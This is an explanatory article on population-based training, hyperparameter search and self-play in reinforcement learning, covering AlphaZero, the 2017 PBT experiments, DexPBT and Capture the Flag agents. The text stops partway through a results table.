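# Population-Based Training and Meta-Learning of Self-Play Agents

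## What does it mean to improve learning itself?

Population-based training is a machine learning method that trains many programs in parallel and replaces the weak ones with altered copies of the strong ones. It is a form of meta-learning, or learning that improves a learning process. Much of the work on both concerns programs that learn games by playing against themselves or one another. DeepMind's AlphaGo made this kind of learning famous in March 2016, when it beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that specialists had expected play at that level to be at least ten years away.

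### A program that learns a board game

A program that learns Othello on a six-by-six board is an example of an agent, a program that acts in an environment and gets better at acting through training. The environment here is the board, the rules and the opponent. The agent's policy determines its move in each position, in practice by assigning a probability to each legal move. The reward is a number that the environment returns only when the game ends: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to increase the expected reward.

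A neural network computes the policy through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the multipliers are the network's weights. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard design, AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every move and a value *v*, which forecasts the final result. In *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2020) trained a lightweight version of AlphaZero on this same small Othello board.

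Training starts from random weights, so play in the first games is close to random. Before each move, the program searches a number of possible continuations (800 in AlphaZero), using the network's move probabilities and position values to pick the promising ones. The search produces better move probabilities than the network's own. After the game, the program compares the network's value *v* for each position with the result *z*. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the program went on to win (*z* = 1), the squared error (*z* − *v*)² is 0.64. A second error term measures how far the network's move probabilities were from those of the search. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total error, and the program uses the updated network to play the next games.

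Other methods don't use the search, but they too learn without anyone labeling the good moves. *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues, 2022) describes policy gradients as a common class. These methods make a move more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

### Why play against yourself?

In the Othello example, the same network plays both sides, which is a form of self-play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. More broadly, the term covers any training in which the opponents, partners or problem-setters are themselves agents in training. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganai and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's work on checkers in the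 1950s, in which both players used one evaluation function and updated it together. AlphaGo still learned partly from expert human moves, which its successor did not need.

Self-play is attractive because it supplies well-matched opponents. A beginner who plays only masters loses every game, and if every game returns −1, the results cannot distinguish a good move from a bad one. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the results is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the learner's chance of winning. The variance is 0.25 against an equal and about 0.01 against an opponent whom the learner beats once in a hundred games. A copy of the learner improves at the same pace as the learner, so it is always close to an equal. A fixed panel of opponents does not improve, and Hernandez and colleagues add that an agent trained against a small panel may fit itself to their habits and lose to anybody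 else.

Self-play replaces human data with a great deal of computation. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and only 64 to train the networks on them.

### The settings that training does not touch

Gradient descent adjusts the weights but not the hyperparameters, such as the number of continuations to search, the number of games to play before each round of training, or the size of each weight update. A full set of hyperparameter values is called a configuration. Wang and colleagues counted twelve hyperparameters in their Othello program and found that training was highly sensitive to them, though not always in the expected direction. For example, more passes over the same games sometimes produced a weaker player.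 With limited computation, more rounds of self-play helped more than deeper search or longer training within each round.

The step size, or learning rate, shows best what is at stake. The update is

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient is the slope of the error. Imagine a network with a single weight *w* and an error of *w*², so that the best value is zero. The gradient is 2*w*, and each step multiplies *w* by (1 − 2 × learning rate). At a learning rate of 0.1 the weight shrinks by a fifth per step and has all but vanished after thirty. At 0.001 it has lost only 18 per cent after a hundred steps, and most of the computation has gone to waste. At 1.1 the multiplier is −1.2: every step overshoots zero and lands farther away on the other side, and after ten steps the weight is six times its original size. Training has diverged. Yu and Zhu (2020), in *Hyper-Parameter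 Optimization*, describe the same two failures in real networks, where nobody can read the right value off a formula.

The best learning rate also changes during training. Each step relies on a small, noisy sample of positions. Large steps make quick progress at first, but they throw the weights back and forth once they are near good values. AlphaZero's learning rate therefore started at 0.2 and dropped to 0.02, 0.002 and 0.0002 during training. *Learning Rate-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on the same intuition, that the best rate depends on the distance still to go, and uses the agent's reward as a rough estimate of that distance. Parker-Holder and colleagues stress a further complication in reinforcement learning: the agent generates its own training data, so the data change whenever the agent does.

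*AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes* (Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the best configuration changes during training. The study divided training into three or four phases. In each phase, it continued training the best agent from the previous phase under 128 configurations, with five random seeds each, and mapped which configurations scored well. It tested three common algorithms, each on one simulated task: balancing a pole, hopping on one leg, or walking on two. The maps changed strongly from phase to phase. The region of good settings shifted for the walker, and the range of workable learning rates widened towards the end for the hopper. This is decent evidence that the best configuration changes, but it comes from three pairs of algorithm and task, none of which involves an opponent.

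In the last phase of the same experiment's walking task, 80 per cent of configurations gave scores that clustered around more than one level. The same settings could produce a good agent or a poor one, so the score from a single run partly reflects luck.

### Two loops, and two things to learn

It helps to separate two processes. The inner loop trains the agent's weights. The outer loop changes how that training is done. Parker-Holder and colleagues write the pair as one nested problem:

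outer loop: choose ζ to maximise *f*(ζ, θ\*)

inner loop: θ\* is the set of weights θ that maximises *J*(θ; ζ)

Here *J* is the reward the agent collects in training, ζ (zeta) stands for all the choices someone has to make about the training, and *f* is the score the outer loop uses to evaluate the finished agent. In the Othello case, evaluating *f* once requires a complete training run.

The two scores can differ, and *f* can be a poor choice. In Connect Four on a five-by-five board, Wang and colleagues saw the program play worse as its training error fell. An outer loop that ranked configurations by training error would have selected the weaker players there.

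Two kinds of meta-learning differ in what goes into ζ. One keeps the update equation above as people wrote it and uses the outer loop to choose settings such as the learning rate. The other uses the outer loop to produce the right-hand side of the equation itself, perhaps as a short program or a second neural network that takes in recent experience and outputs a change to the weights. Parker-Holder and colleagues let ζ range from one hyperparameter to an entire algorithm, and there is a continuum between these extremes. Searching over settings can at best find the best version of an existing rule. Searching over rules may find something better, but the space is so much larger that the search may also find nothing.

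### The older ways of finding settings

Theory gives little help in choosing a configuration, and Plaat writes that a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning is still future work. So people try configurations out. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) divides the usual methods into parallel search, which runs many trainings at once and needs many machines, and sequential search, which takes longer because it runs a few at a time and uses their results to choose the next ones.

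Hand tuning is sequential, because a researcher trains the program, looks at the result and changes something before training it again. This works tolerably when researchers have experience to draw on, but badly when settings interact, because people tend to change one thing at a time. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that automated tuning at DeepMind found good values far from the hand-picked ones, including some that people could not have found by adjusting one or even two settings at a time.

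Grid search picks a few values for every hyperparameter and tries all combinations. Twelve hyperparameters at three values each make 531,441 combinations. One run of the small Othello program took two to three days on one graphics processor, so a full grid would take roughly 2,900 to 4,400 years on that processor. Wang and colleagues took the usual approach of varying one hyperparameter at a time, which takes 25 runs but can't detect interactions between hyperparameters. They then ran a full grid on only four hyperparameters, which takes 81 runs.

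Random search draws each configuration at random from the permitted ranges, and it is usually no worse than grid search. With 81 runs over four hyperparameters, a grid of three values each tests only three learning rates, 27 times each, while random search tests 81. Random search therefore makes much better use of the machines if the learning rate is what matters.

Bayesian optimisation is a sequential search that uses a statistical model instead of the researcher's hunches. The model uses the results of earlier runs to predict a score for every untried configuration, with a margin of uncertainty. The method then tries the configuration with the highest expected improvement, E[max(*f* − *f*\*, 0)], which is the average amount by which its score *f* would exceed the score to beat, *f*\*, counting any shortfall as zero. It can therefore choose an uncertain configuration over a safer one with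 a slightly higher predicted score. After each trial, it updates the model with the result and repeats the process.

For AlphaGo the saving was large. Testing a single value of one setting had taken 1,000 games and 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, and a one-at-a-time sweep of six settings with five values each would have taken 8.3 days. Bayesian optimisation made do with 50 games per candidate. It raised the win rate of two successive versions, measured against the same version before tuning, from 50 per cent to 63.2 and 64.4 per cent. These were settings for playing, though, not for training. A trial meant a batch of games with a finished network. Where a trial means a whole training run, the waiting comes back, as the costs of 25 runs of the small Othello program show:

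| Method | Processors in use at once | Waiting time | Does a run benefit from earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tuning | 1 | 50–75 days | Yes, through the researcher's judgement |
| Grid or random search | 25 | 2–3 days | No |
| Bayesian optimisation, one run at a time | 1 | 50–75 days | Yes, through the model |
| Bayesian optimisation, five runs at a time | 5 | 10–15 days | Partly |

The total computation is the same in every row. What differs is how long somebody waits and how well the later runs are chosen.

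All of these methods start every trial from random weights, so the training in losing runs is wasted. They also choose each trial's settings in advance, although the best settings change during training. Searching over whole schedules with these methods is impractical, because three possible learning rates at ten points in training already make 59,049 schedules. Stopping poor runs early saves some computation, but early scores in reinforcement learning are a poor guide to final ones, so Mohan and colleagues trained their candidates to the end before choosing among them. Jaderberg and colleagues proposed population-based training as a bridge between parallel and sequential search. It copies and alters agents during training instead of starting over.

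### Once, or again and again?

Suppose a selector, the rule or program that decides which configurations survive, finds one that lets the Othello program reach the same strength in half the time. The search took 25 full runs, and each later run saves half a run, so 50 later runs save as much computation as the search used. Reuse on that scale is plausible because AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with the same settings, apart from an adjustment to the noise that makes it try unusual moves.

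Once a selector that finds the best learners has sped up learning, further rounds of search may give no more gains, a run of shrinking gains, or recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further ones. If every round doubled the speed of learning, ten rounds would make it about a thousand times faster. If the first round added 100 per cent, the next 50, the next 25 and so on, learning would never reach five times its original speed, however long the search went on. Learning improves steadily in both cases, and after one or two rounds they are hard to tell apart.

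AlphaGo's development shows the problem on a small scale. Chen and colleagues tuned fast versions of the program, whose games served as training data for its networks, and they applied what they learned to the next version, so the gains built on one another. For four key versions of the fast player, tuning added 300, 285, 145 and 129 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 games in a hundred. If those versions are listed in chronological order, the gain from tuning more than halved. The tuner was a modified copy of an existing software package called Spearmint, and it did not become better at tuning when the Go player became stronger. The engineers did get better at tuning, because they learned from each round which settings were worth adjusting.

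## How does population-based training work?

Population-based training starts as a random search, with a group of agents (forty, for instance) that each have random weights and a random configuration. Unlike random search, it compares the agents' scores while they train, and each agent follows the same short routine to decide whether to continue or copy a better agent.

### Five operations in a loop

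Each agent carries four things: its weights θ, its hyperparameters *h*, its latest score *p* and a count *t* of the steps it has taken. Jaderberg and colleagues build the method from five operations, which every agent repeats until training ends:

1. *Step* makes one gradient-descent update of θ under the current *h*. This is the inner loop of ordinary training.
2. *Eval* measures the score *p*, which serves as the agent's fitness. In the game experiments, *p* was the average reward over the last ten episodes, an episode being one complete attempt at the task.
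3. *Ready* checks whether the agent has trained long enough since its last change for a comparison to mean anything. In the games the wait was between one and ten million moves.
4. *Exploit* compares the agent with others and, if it is doing badly, overwrites its θ and *h* with those of a better agent.
5. *Explore* alters the copied *h*, and the agent goes back to the first operation.

The simplest rule for the exploit move is truncation selection, which ranks all agents by score. Each agent in the bottom 20 per cent copies a random agent from the top 20 per cent, so in a population of forty the eight lowest agents copy from the eight highest. Alternatively, an agent picks one other agent at random and compares the rewards from their last ten episodes using Welch's t-test. It copies the other agent only if that agent's average is higher and chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap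 of that size. Truncation replaces eight agents in every round even when all forty are equally good, whereas the t-test may replace none.

The usual explore step randomly multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, independently of the others. An agent that copies a learning rate of 0.001 then trains with 0.0008 or 0.0012. Alternatively, a hyperparameter can be redrawn from its original range with some fixed probability. Neither method changes the copied weights.

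Because fitness is not used to compute the gradient, it can be a quantity that gradient descent cannot optimize. In the 2017 translation experiment, gradient descent reduced the network's errors in predicting words, while the outer loop selected for BLEU, a measure of how much a finished translation overlaps with human ones.

In the original version of population-based training, agents write their scores and copies of their weights to a shared store. Each agent reads the store and decides whether to copy another, without a central program or any need to wait for the rest. The agents therefore share the role of "selector", but a single machine can also fill it. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) moved every decision to a central controller at Google. Each worker trains for a short stretch, reports its score and requests its next instructions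 from the controller. The worker doesn't need data about the rest of the population, and if a more urgent job takes over its machine, the controller can give the task to another worker.

### A toy problem with two workers

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the method on a problem small enough to do by hand. An agent has two weights, θ₀ and θ₁, and its true score is

*Q* = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²)

The best possible score is 1.2, with both weights at zero. Training cannot use this formula, though. It can only follow the slope of a stand-in,

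*Q̂* = 1.2 − (*h*₀θ₀² + *h*₁θ₁²)

where *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the hyperparameters. Two workers start at [0.9, 0.9], where the true score is −0.42. Worker A has *h* = [1, 0] and can improve only θ₀, while worker B has *h* = [0, 1] and can improve only θ₁. On its own, A brings θ₀ down to zero and leaves θ₁ at 0.9, which gives a score of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. B ends at the same score with the weights reversed.

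Suppose the weaker worker now copies the other's weights after every four steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 (chosen for this illustration, not taken from the paper), each step reduces the weight that a worker can change by a fifth. To keep the arithmetic short, each worker keeps its own *h*, and B copies if the two tie.

| Steps | Worker A: weights | Worker A: score | Worker B: weights | Worker B: score | What happens next |
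|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.90, 0.90] | −0.42 | [0.90, 0.90] | −0.42 | Both train |
| 4 | [0.37, 0.90] | 0.25 | [0.90, 0.37] | 0.25 | B copies A |
| 8 | [0.15, 0.90] | 0.37 | [0.37, 0.37] | 0.93 | A copies B |
| 12 | [0.15, 0.37] | 1.04 | [0.37, 0.15] | 1.04 | B copies A |
| 16 | [0.06, 0.37] | 1.06 | [0.15, 0.15] | 1.15 | A copies B |

Each worker gains the other's progress on the weight it cannot change itself. After sixteen steps B reaches 1.15, and a few more rounds bring both workers close to 1.2. In the paper's version, the worker that copies also changes its update direction slightly, and the pair reaches the optimum. Separate runs with only copying and with only direction changes showed that most of the gain came from copying.

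The problem favors the method because each worker has exactly what the other lacks, and neither setting can solve the problem alone. A single worker with *h* = [1, 1] could solve it without a population, but the example assumes that nobody knows to try that setting.

### The results of 2017

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of task:

| Task | Population | Measure | Baseline | Population-based training |
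|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 three-dimensional levels | 40 | Share of human score | 93% | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | Share of human score | 147% | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | Share of human score | 36% | 39% |
| English–German translation | 32 | BLEU | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The Inception score uses an image classifier to rate generated images, and higher is better. In the three sets of games, the baseline was a random search with the same number of agents, trained for the same number of steps.

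The gains were uneven. In DeepMind Lab, scores rose on twelve of the fifteen levels, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on two. In one maze where the agent must remember a goal's location, the score rose from 114 to 149. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the best agent's score rose from 6,506 points to 9,001, a record at the time for programs that receive only screen pixels. The StarCraft II agents gained little, but the method could change only one of their hyperparameters, the learning rate.

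The small gains in translation and image generation were over stronger baselines. The translation baseline used a learning-rate schedule that people had already refined through hand tuning and Bayesian optimisation. It scored the 22.30 BLEU shown in the table, while the network's original configuration reached 21.23 in the same number of steps. For the image generator, the researchers tried a range of decaying learning rates and used the best as their baseline.

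### Where does the gain come from?

An agent's final score in such a run may come from copied weights, better hyperparameters, or hyperparameters that changed at the right time. Jaderberg and colleagues tested parts of the method separately on four DeepMind Lab levels, with twenty agents each. In one version, the agents copied and altered hyperparameters but kept their own weights. In another, they copied weights but did not change their hyperparameters.

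| Level | Random search | Settings only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Only the full method beat random search on all four levels. Copying weights alone beat it on two levels and did worse on the other two, and tuning settings alone beat it only in the water maze. Settings that suit a strong agent may not suit the weak agent that copies them, which would explain why tuning settings alone did poorly, but nobody tested this. The paper concludes that the combination matters. The results support that, but four levels are too few to show how much each part contributes.

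In a further experiment, agents trained for a whole run with the settings fixed at the values the population had reached by the end of training. They did worse than agents trained with the full method, which suggests that changing the settings over time helps. But this was a weak baseline, because settings that suit the end of training, such as a low learning rate, are often a poor choice for the start. A comparison with the best fixed settings from a long search would have been fairer.

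Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, tested weight copying without hyperparameter tuning on simulated bodies that learn to move. All 32 agents kept the same default hyperparameters throughout. Copying alone still beat 32 independent agents on two tasks, a running "cheetah" and a two-legged walker. On both tasks, results got worse when the population also tuned hyperparameters. Doulazmi and colleagues infer that a considerable share of the gains from population methods comes from spreading the results of lucky runs rather than from good tuning.

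Population size also matters. With ten agents on the Atari games, population-based training did worse than random search on two games out of four. In Amidar, for example, it scored 1,511 against random search's 1,742. With twenty agents it did better on all four games, and with eighty it scored 3,018 in Amidar against 2,055. Jaderberg and colleagues found that twenty to forty agents were enough for consistent gains, with diminishing returns beyond that. A small population soon consists of copies of one or two agents, and if those are stuck, there is no better agent to copy. The scores are averages over only three repeats, and some varied by several hundred points.

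### Why the result is a schedule

Suppose that agent 12 trains for ten million moves at a learning rate of 0.001. Agent 30 then copies it and continues at 0.0008. Later, agent 5 copies agent 30 and continues at 0.00096. If agent 5 wins, its weights have been through all three learning rates in turn, and no single value describes how they came about. In symbols, the final weights are

θ = step(… step(step(θ₁ | *h*₁) | *h*₂) … | *h*ₜ)

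where θ₁ stands for the starting weights and each *h* is the configuration in force at that point. Following the chain of copies backwards from the winner yields the sequence *h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₜ, which is a schedule.

Population-based training builds this schedule stage by stage and keeps whatever has worked so far, so it favours early gains. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) proposes a way to correct this weakness. The fixed multipliers and the wait between rounds also limit how fast settings can change, unless agents sometimes resample them. For example, cutting a learning rate to a tenth takes eleven successive multiplications by 0.8.

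People usually write schedules as simple formulas. The exponential decay that Yu and Zhu describe has two constants, a starting rate and a speed of decay. Some of the schedules that populations found in 2017 looked much like this. In translation, the learning rate started low, rose a thousandfold and then fell roughly exponentially, as in the schedule people had worked out by hand. The same experiment also produced a schedule few people would have thought to try for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising. The dropout rate rose almost tenfold, fell back to its starting value and then rose slowly again. Language models trained this way also follow irregular schedules, according to *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026).

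A schedule of settings from a single winning lineage is hard to interpret, because some of its changes may have helped and others may only have done no harm. Still, the service that Li and colleagues built can replay a winner's whole schedule on new data with a single agent, so several later runs can reuse the result of one compute-intensive search.

### What a population costs

Because the agents train in parallel, population-based training takes about as long as one ordinary run. However, forty agents use forty times as much computation as one, and usually only one of them is of interest at the end.

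Li and colleagues tested this trade-off in a system that generates human speech, using five workers with 18 graphics processors each. They compared a population of five with a population of twenty whose members took turns on the same workers, which made each generation take about three times as long. The population of five scored better for the same total computation, while the population of twenty scored better for the same number of training steps per agent. A small population is therefore better for a model that will be trained only once, and a large one makes sense if the schedule will be reused. These results come from one model with one adjustable hyperparameter, the learning rate.

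The 2017 game experiments gave PBT and random search the same total computation. But random search is a weak baseline, especially when it samples from wide ranges, such as the 500-fold range of learning rates in DeepMind Lab. Stronger baselines waste less computation on poor runs, change settings during training, or do both. For example, ASHA, from *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018), stops weak runs early and uses the computation saved on more promising ones.

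Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, ran a fairer comparison on eight tasks in image classification and simulated movement. Every method had a budget of eight full training runs. The baselines were random search, ASHA and a Bayesian method called SMAC3, all of which could choose the shape of a learning-rate schedule in advance. A new variant of population-based training clearly outperformed all three. It restarts the population whenever progress stalls and doubles the interval between selections each time.

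The older variants were sensitive to that interval. They did best on a simulated humanoid when they selected after every 10 or 33 per cent of the training, and on a one-legged hopper after every 1 or 3.3 per cent. The interval therefore needs tuning itself, although the method was meant to spare people that work. Chebykin and colleagues tried four intervals for each older variant, which took four times the computation of a single attempt.

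Population-based training can do worse than random search if the interval between selections is badly chosen. Doulazmi and colleagues trained 32 agents on five movement tasks and selected among them every million steps. After 50 million steps, population-based training was ahead of random search on three tasks and close behind on a fourth. After a billion steps, random search led on four of the five, scoring 7,005 on the two-legged walker while population-based training scored 3,870. Most populations with less frequent selection beat random search over the same billion steps, so the frequent selection was more to blame than the use of a population.

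### Selection by luck

A method that keeps the highest-scoring agents in a population also tends to keep the luckiest. Suppose forty equally good agents have a true average of 100 points per episode, and single-episode scores have a standard deviation of 30. An average over ten episodes then has a standard deviation of 30/√10, or about 9.5. If these averages follow a bell curve, the highest of the forty lies about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent will appear to score about 120. On a fresh set of episodes, it will average 100 like the others. The overstatement is about 15 points with ten agents and about 23 with eighty.

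Real agents differ, and selection does find better ones. Suppose the true scores of the forty agents also have a standard deviation of 9.5. The leader's measured score will then be about 129, but its true score will average only about 114, because half of its lead is luck.

In the 2017 game experiments, the researchers reported the best agent from both the random search and the population. Selecting the best agent probably inflates both scores by similar amounts, so the difference between them is more reliable than either score alone. This bias does not cancel out in a comparison with human players.

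The best safeguard against selection by luck is to select on one set of data and report on another. In the translation experiment, population-based training improved BLEU by 0.52 points, from 23.71 to 24.23, on the sentences used for selection, but by only 0.35 points on separate test sentences. Selection by luck would cause that kind of shrinkage, although the two sets of sentences also differ in other ways. For the image generator, the researchers selected with one classifier and reported with another, and the gain did not shrink.

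Luck does more damage during training than in the final report, because every round of selection acts on it. If all forty agents were equally good, a t-test at the usual 5 per cent level would still lead about one of them to copy another in each round, and truncation would lead eight to do so. These copies bring no improvement, and each replaces an agent that was different. Under truncation, a family that stays at the top can grow from one agent to all forty in seven rounds (2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32, 40). In the family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues drew for the Atari and image experiments, every final agent descended from a single starting agent, although several large families had survived for a long time before that.

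An agent can make real progress by luck. If it happens to find the goal of a maze early in training and learns the way there, it has better weights than the other agents, and copying them helps the whole population. But population-based training also copies the agent's hyperparameters, whether or not they contributed to the discovery.

### Robot hands without a controller

*DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) trained simulated robot arms with four-fingered hands to grasp, throw and turn objects. To keep one lucky agent from taking over the population, it begins selection only after 200 million steps, which gives the agents time to develop in different directions. It also exempts an agent from selection for 50 million steps after its settings change, because a change that helps later may hurt at first.

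The system has no central controller. Each agent runs on its own graphics processor and communicates only through a shared folder of scores and saved weights. Agents are ranked by fitness, which depends on how precisely and how many times in a row they complete the task. An agent that joins late compares its score with those the others had after the same amount of experience. The top 30 per cent continue unchanged, the middle 40 per cent keep their weights but may get new settings, and the bottom 30 per cent copy agents from the top group and alter their settings. These settings include the weights on parts of the reward, such as the bonus for picking up the object.

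Population-based training with eight agents did better than eight independent runs on every task, using the same total computation. In the hardest one-armed task, which requires moving an object to a series of positions and orientations, none of the independent runs reached the required precision of one centimetre. Populations of 16 and 32 did better still, and the best agent in the population of 32 averaged more than 42 successes in a row out of a possible 50. However, Petrenko and colleagues gave all the independent runs the same hand-picked settings and varied only the random seed, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of sharing weights from the benefit of trying other settings.

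## What changes when the agents learn by playing one another?

In the robot-hand experiments, an agent's fitness depended only on how well it handled the object. When agents play one another, fitness also depends on the opponents, so an agent with the same weights can score well in one population and badly in another.

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent's average score depends on its opponents as well as its own play. Suppose a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. In a large population, half of the agents always play rock, 30 per cent always play paper and 20 per cent always play scissors. An agent that always plays paper beats half of its opponents and loses to a fifth of them, so it averages +0.3. If the shares of rock and scissors swap, the same agent averages −0.3. A selection rule that ranks agents by average score would copy the paper player in the first population and drop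 it in the second.

Agents' scores against one another don't show whether the population as a whole is improving. Whenever one agent wins, another loses, so the average win rate is 50 per cent whether the agents are beginners or experts. To measure improvement, researchers need to test the agents against opponents that stay the same, such as scripted programs or saved copies of older agents.

### Elo ratings

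The usual measure of skill in such populations is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. It turns the difference between two players' ratings into a predicted chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is A's rating minus B's. Solving for *d* gives

*d* = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

If A wins 70 per cent of the games, P / (1 − P) is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The logarithm of that is 0.368, so the gap is about 147 points. To rate a whole population, a program searches for the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. Only the differences between ratings matter, so somebody has to set one player's rating arbitrarily, for example by giving a scripted bot 1,000 points.

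A single number per player cannot describe every pattern of results. Suppose A beats B in 70 per cent of games and B beats C just as often. The formula then puts A 294 points above C and predicts that A will win 84 per cent of their games. If C instead beats A 70 per cent of the time, the best fit gives all three players the same rating and predicts an even match in every pairing, although all three pairings are lopsided.

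### Why self-play can go in circles

Rock-paper-scissors has this pattern, and the simplest form of self-play fails on it. A learner that mostly plays rock faces a copy that mostly plays rock, so training moves it towards paper. Its copy now plays paper too, so training moves it towards scissors and then back to rock. After three rounds the learner is back where it started, even though it seemed to improve steadily because each version beat the one before it.

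One remedy is to keep the old versions as opponents. Against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, every move averages zero, so the learner gains nothing by favouring one. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the general method, fictitious self-play, in which the learner trains against a uniform mixture of all its previous policies. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, that mixture approaches a Nash equilibrium, from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose at random, giving each move a one-third chance.

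A population of agents trained at the same time can do a similar job, as long as its members play differently. Thirty agents that all play rock teach a learner no more than one does. Selection can reduce this variety and cause population-based training to cycle too. In the first population above, a selector would copy the paper players until almost every agent played paper, and then scissors would start to win.

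Real games have cycles too, though usually less perfect ones. In *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training*, Wu, Wei and Wu (2020) trained eight separate programs to play Go on a nine-by-nine board and let them play one another at intervals. At one point, every program was losing to at least one of the others. Each pair played only 100 games, so a few of the narrow results may have been due to chance.

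How much does varied company help? McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained populations of different sizes on four simple grid games. The larger populations contained more varied behaviour: two agents in the same situation were more likely to choose different actions. In a team game of capturing flags, the Elo rating rose with the number of agents:

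| Agents in the population | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 751 | 936 | 1,042 | 1,123 | 1,145 |

Going from one agent to two adds 185 points, enough to win about 74 games in a hundred, while going from eight to sixteen adds 22 points, enough to win about 53. Larger populations also did better in a cooking game for two partners, but population size made no difference in an apple-harvesting game or a traffic game. McKee and colleagues trained every population until its rewards levelled off, so the comparison does not control for total computation. The study describes no copying between agents, so its results suggest that having more agents to train with can be enough to help in some games.

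### Thirty agents play Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues combined full population-based training with varied teammates and opponents in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018; later version in *Science*, 2019). Their agents played Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena in which two teams of two compete for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player scores by carrying the other team's flag home while their own team's flag is at its base. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their base, and a tagged flag carrier drops the flag.

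The agents received an 84 by 84 pixel picture and the game's points, and they had no way to communicate outside the game. Fifteen times a second, each agent chose one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. A five-minute game therefore involved 4,500 decisions but ended in a single win, draw or loss. Training discounted future rewards by 1 per cent per decision, so a reward ten seconds away counted for about a fifth of its value, and a result five minutes away counted for almost nothing. Agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing.

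Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own internal reward. The game registers thirteen kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or conceding a capture. Each agent carried a table of thirteen reward weights, one for each event, and it learned from those. The two loops then have different objectives:

inner loop: choose the network's weights θ to maximise E[Σ γᵗ *w*(ρₜ)]

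outer loop: choose *w* and φ to maximise P(the agent's team wins)

Here ρₜ is the event at step *t*, *w*(ρₜ) is the agent's own reward for it, and γ is the per-step discount of 0.99. The other hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, are written as φ. The outer loop thus searches over configurations that include the reward itself.

For each training game, the system picked one of the thirty agents at random and then chose three more, with a preference for agents of similar skill. It used Elo ratings to estimate the first agent's chance P of beating each candidate. The probability of choosing a candidate was proportional to

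exp(−(P − 0.5)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/6

A candidate as strong as the first agent got a weight of 1, one that the first agent would beat two times in three got 0.61, and one that it would beat five times in six got 0.14. The system then split the four agents into two teams at random, so each agent had to cope with changing partners and opponents.

Selection also used the ratings. At intervals, the system compared each agent with another by estimating how a team of two copies of the first would do against a team of two copies of the second. In the 2018 preprint, an agent copies the other if its estimated chance of winning is "less than 70%". This probably means that the better agent must have at least a 70 per cent chance of winning, because the copier is also described as the losing agent. Taken literally, the rule would make an agent copy an opponent that it beats six times in ten. A team's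 rating is the sum of its members' ratings, so a 70 per cent chance of winning means a gap of 147 points between the teams, or about 74 points between the agents.

An agent that copied a better one took its network weights, reward weights and hyperparameters. Nearly every copied setting then had a 5 per cent chance of going up or down by 20 per cent. If each reward weight changes independently, about half of all copies keep all thirteen reward weights unchanged (0.95¹³ = 0.51). This is much gentler than the usual explore step of 2017, which altered every copied hyperparameter. Each change was followed by a burn-in of 1,000 games, during which the agent could learn but its settings could not change again. Training lasted about 450,000 games per agent.

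### What did each part add?

Jaderberg and colleagues trained several reduced versions of the system. One of their tests was a game called fetch, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of the same agent collected as many flags as they could on unfamiliar maps, and none of the versions in this table had trained on that task:

| Version | Training partners and opponents | Reward | Flags per match |
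|---|---|---|---|
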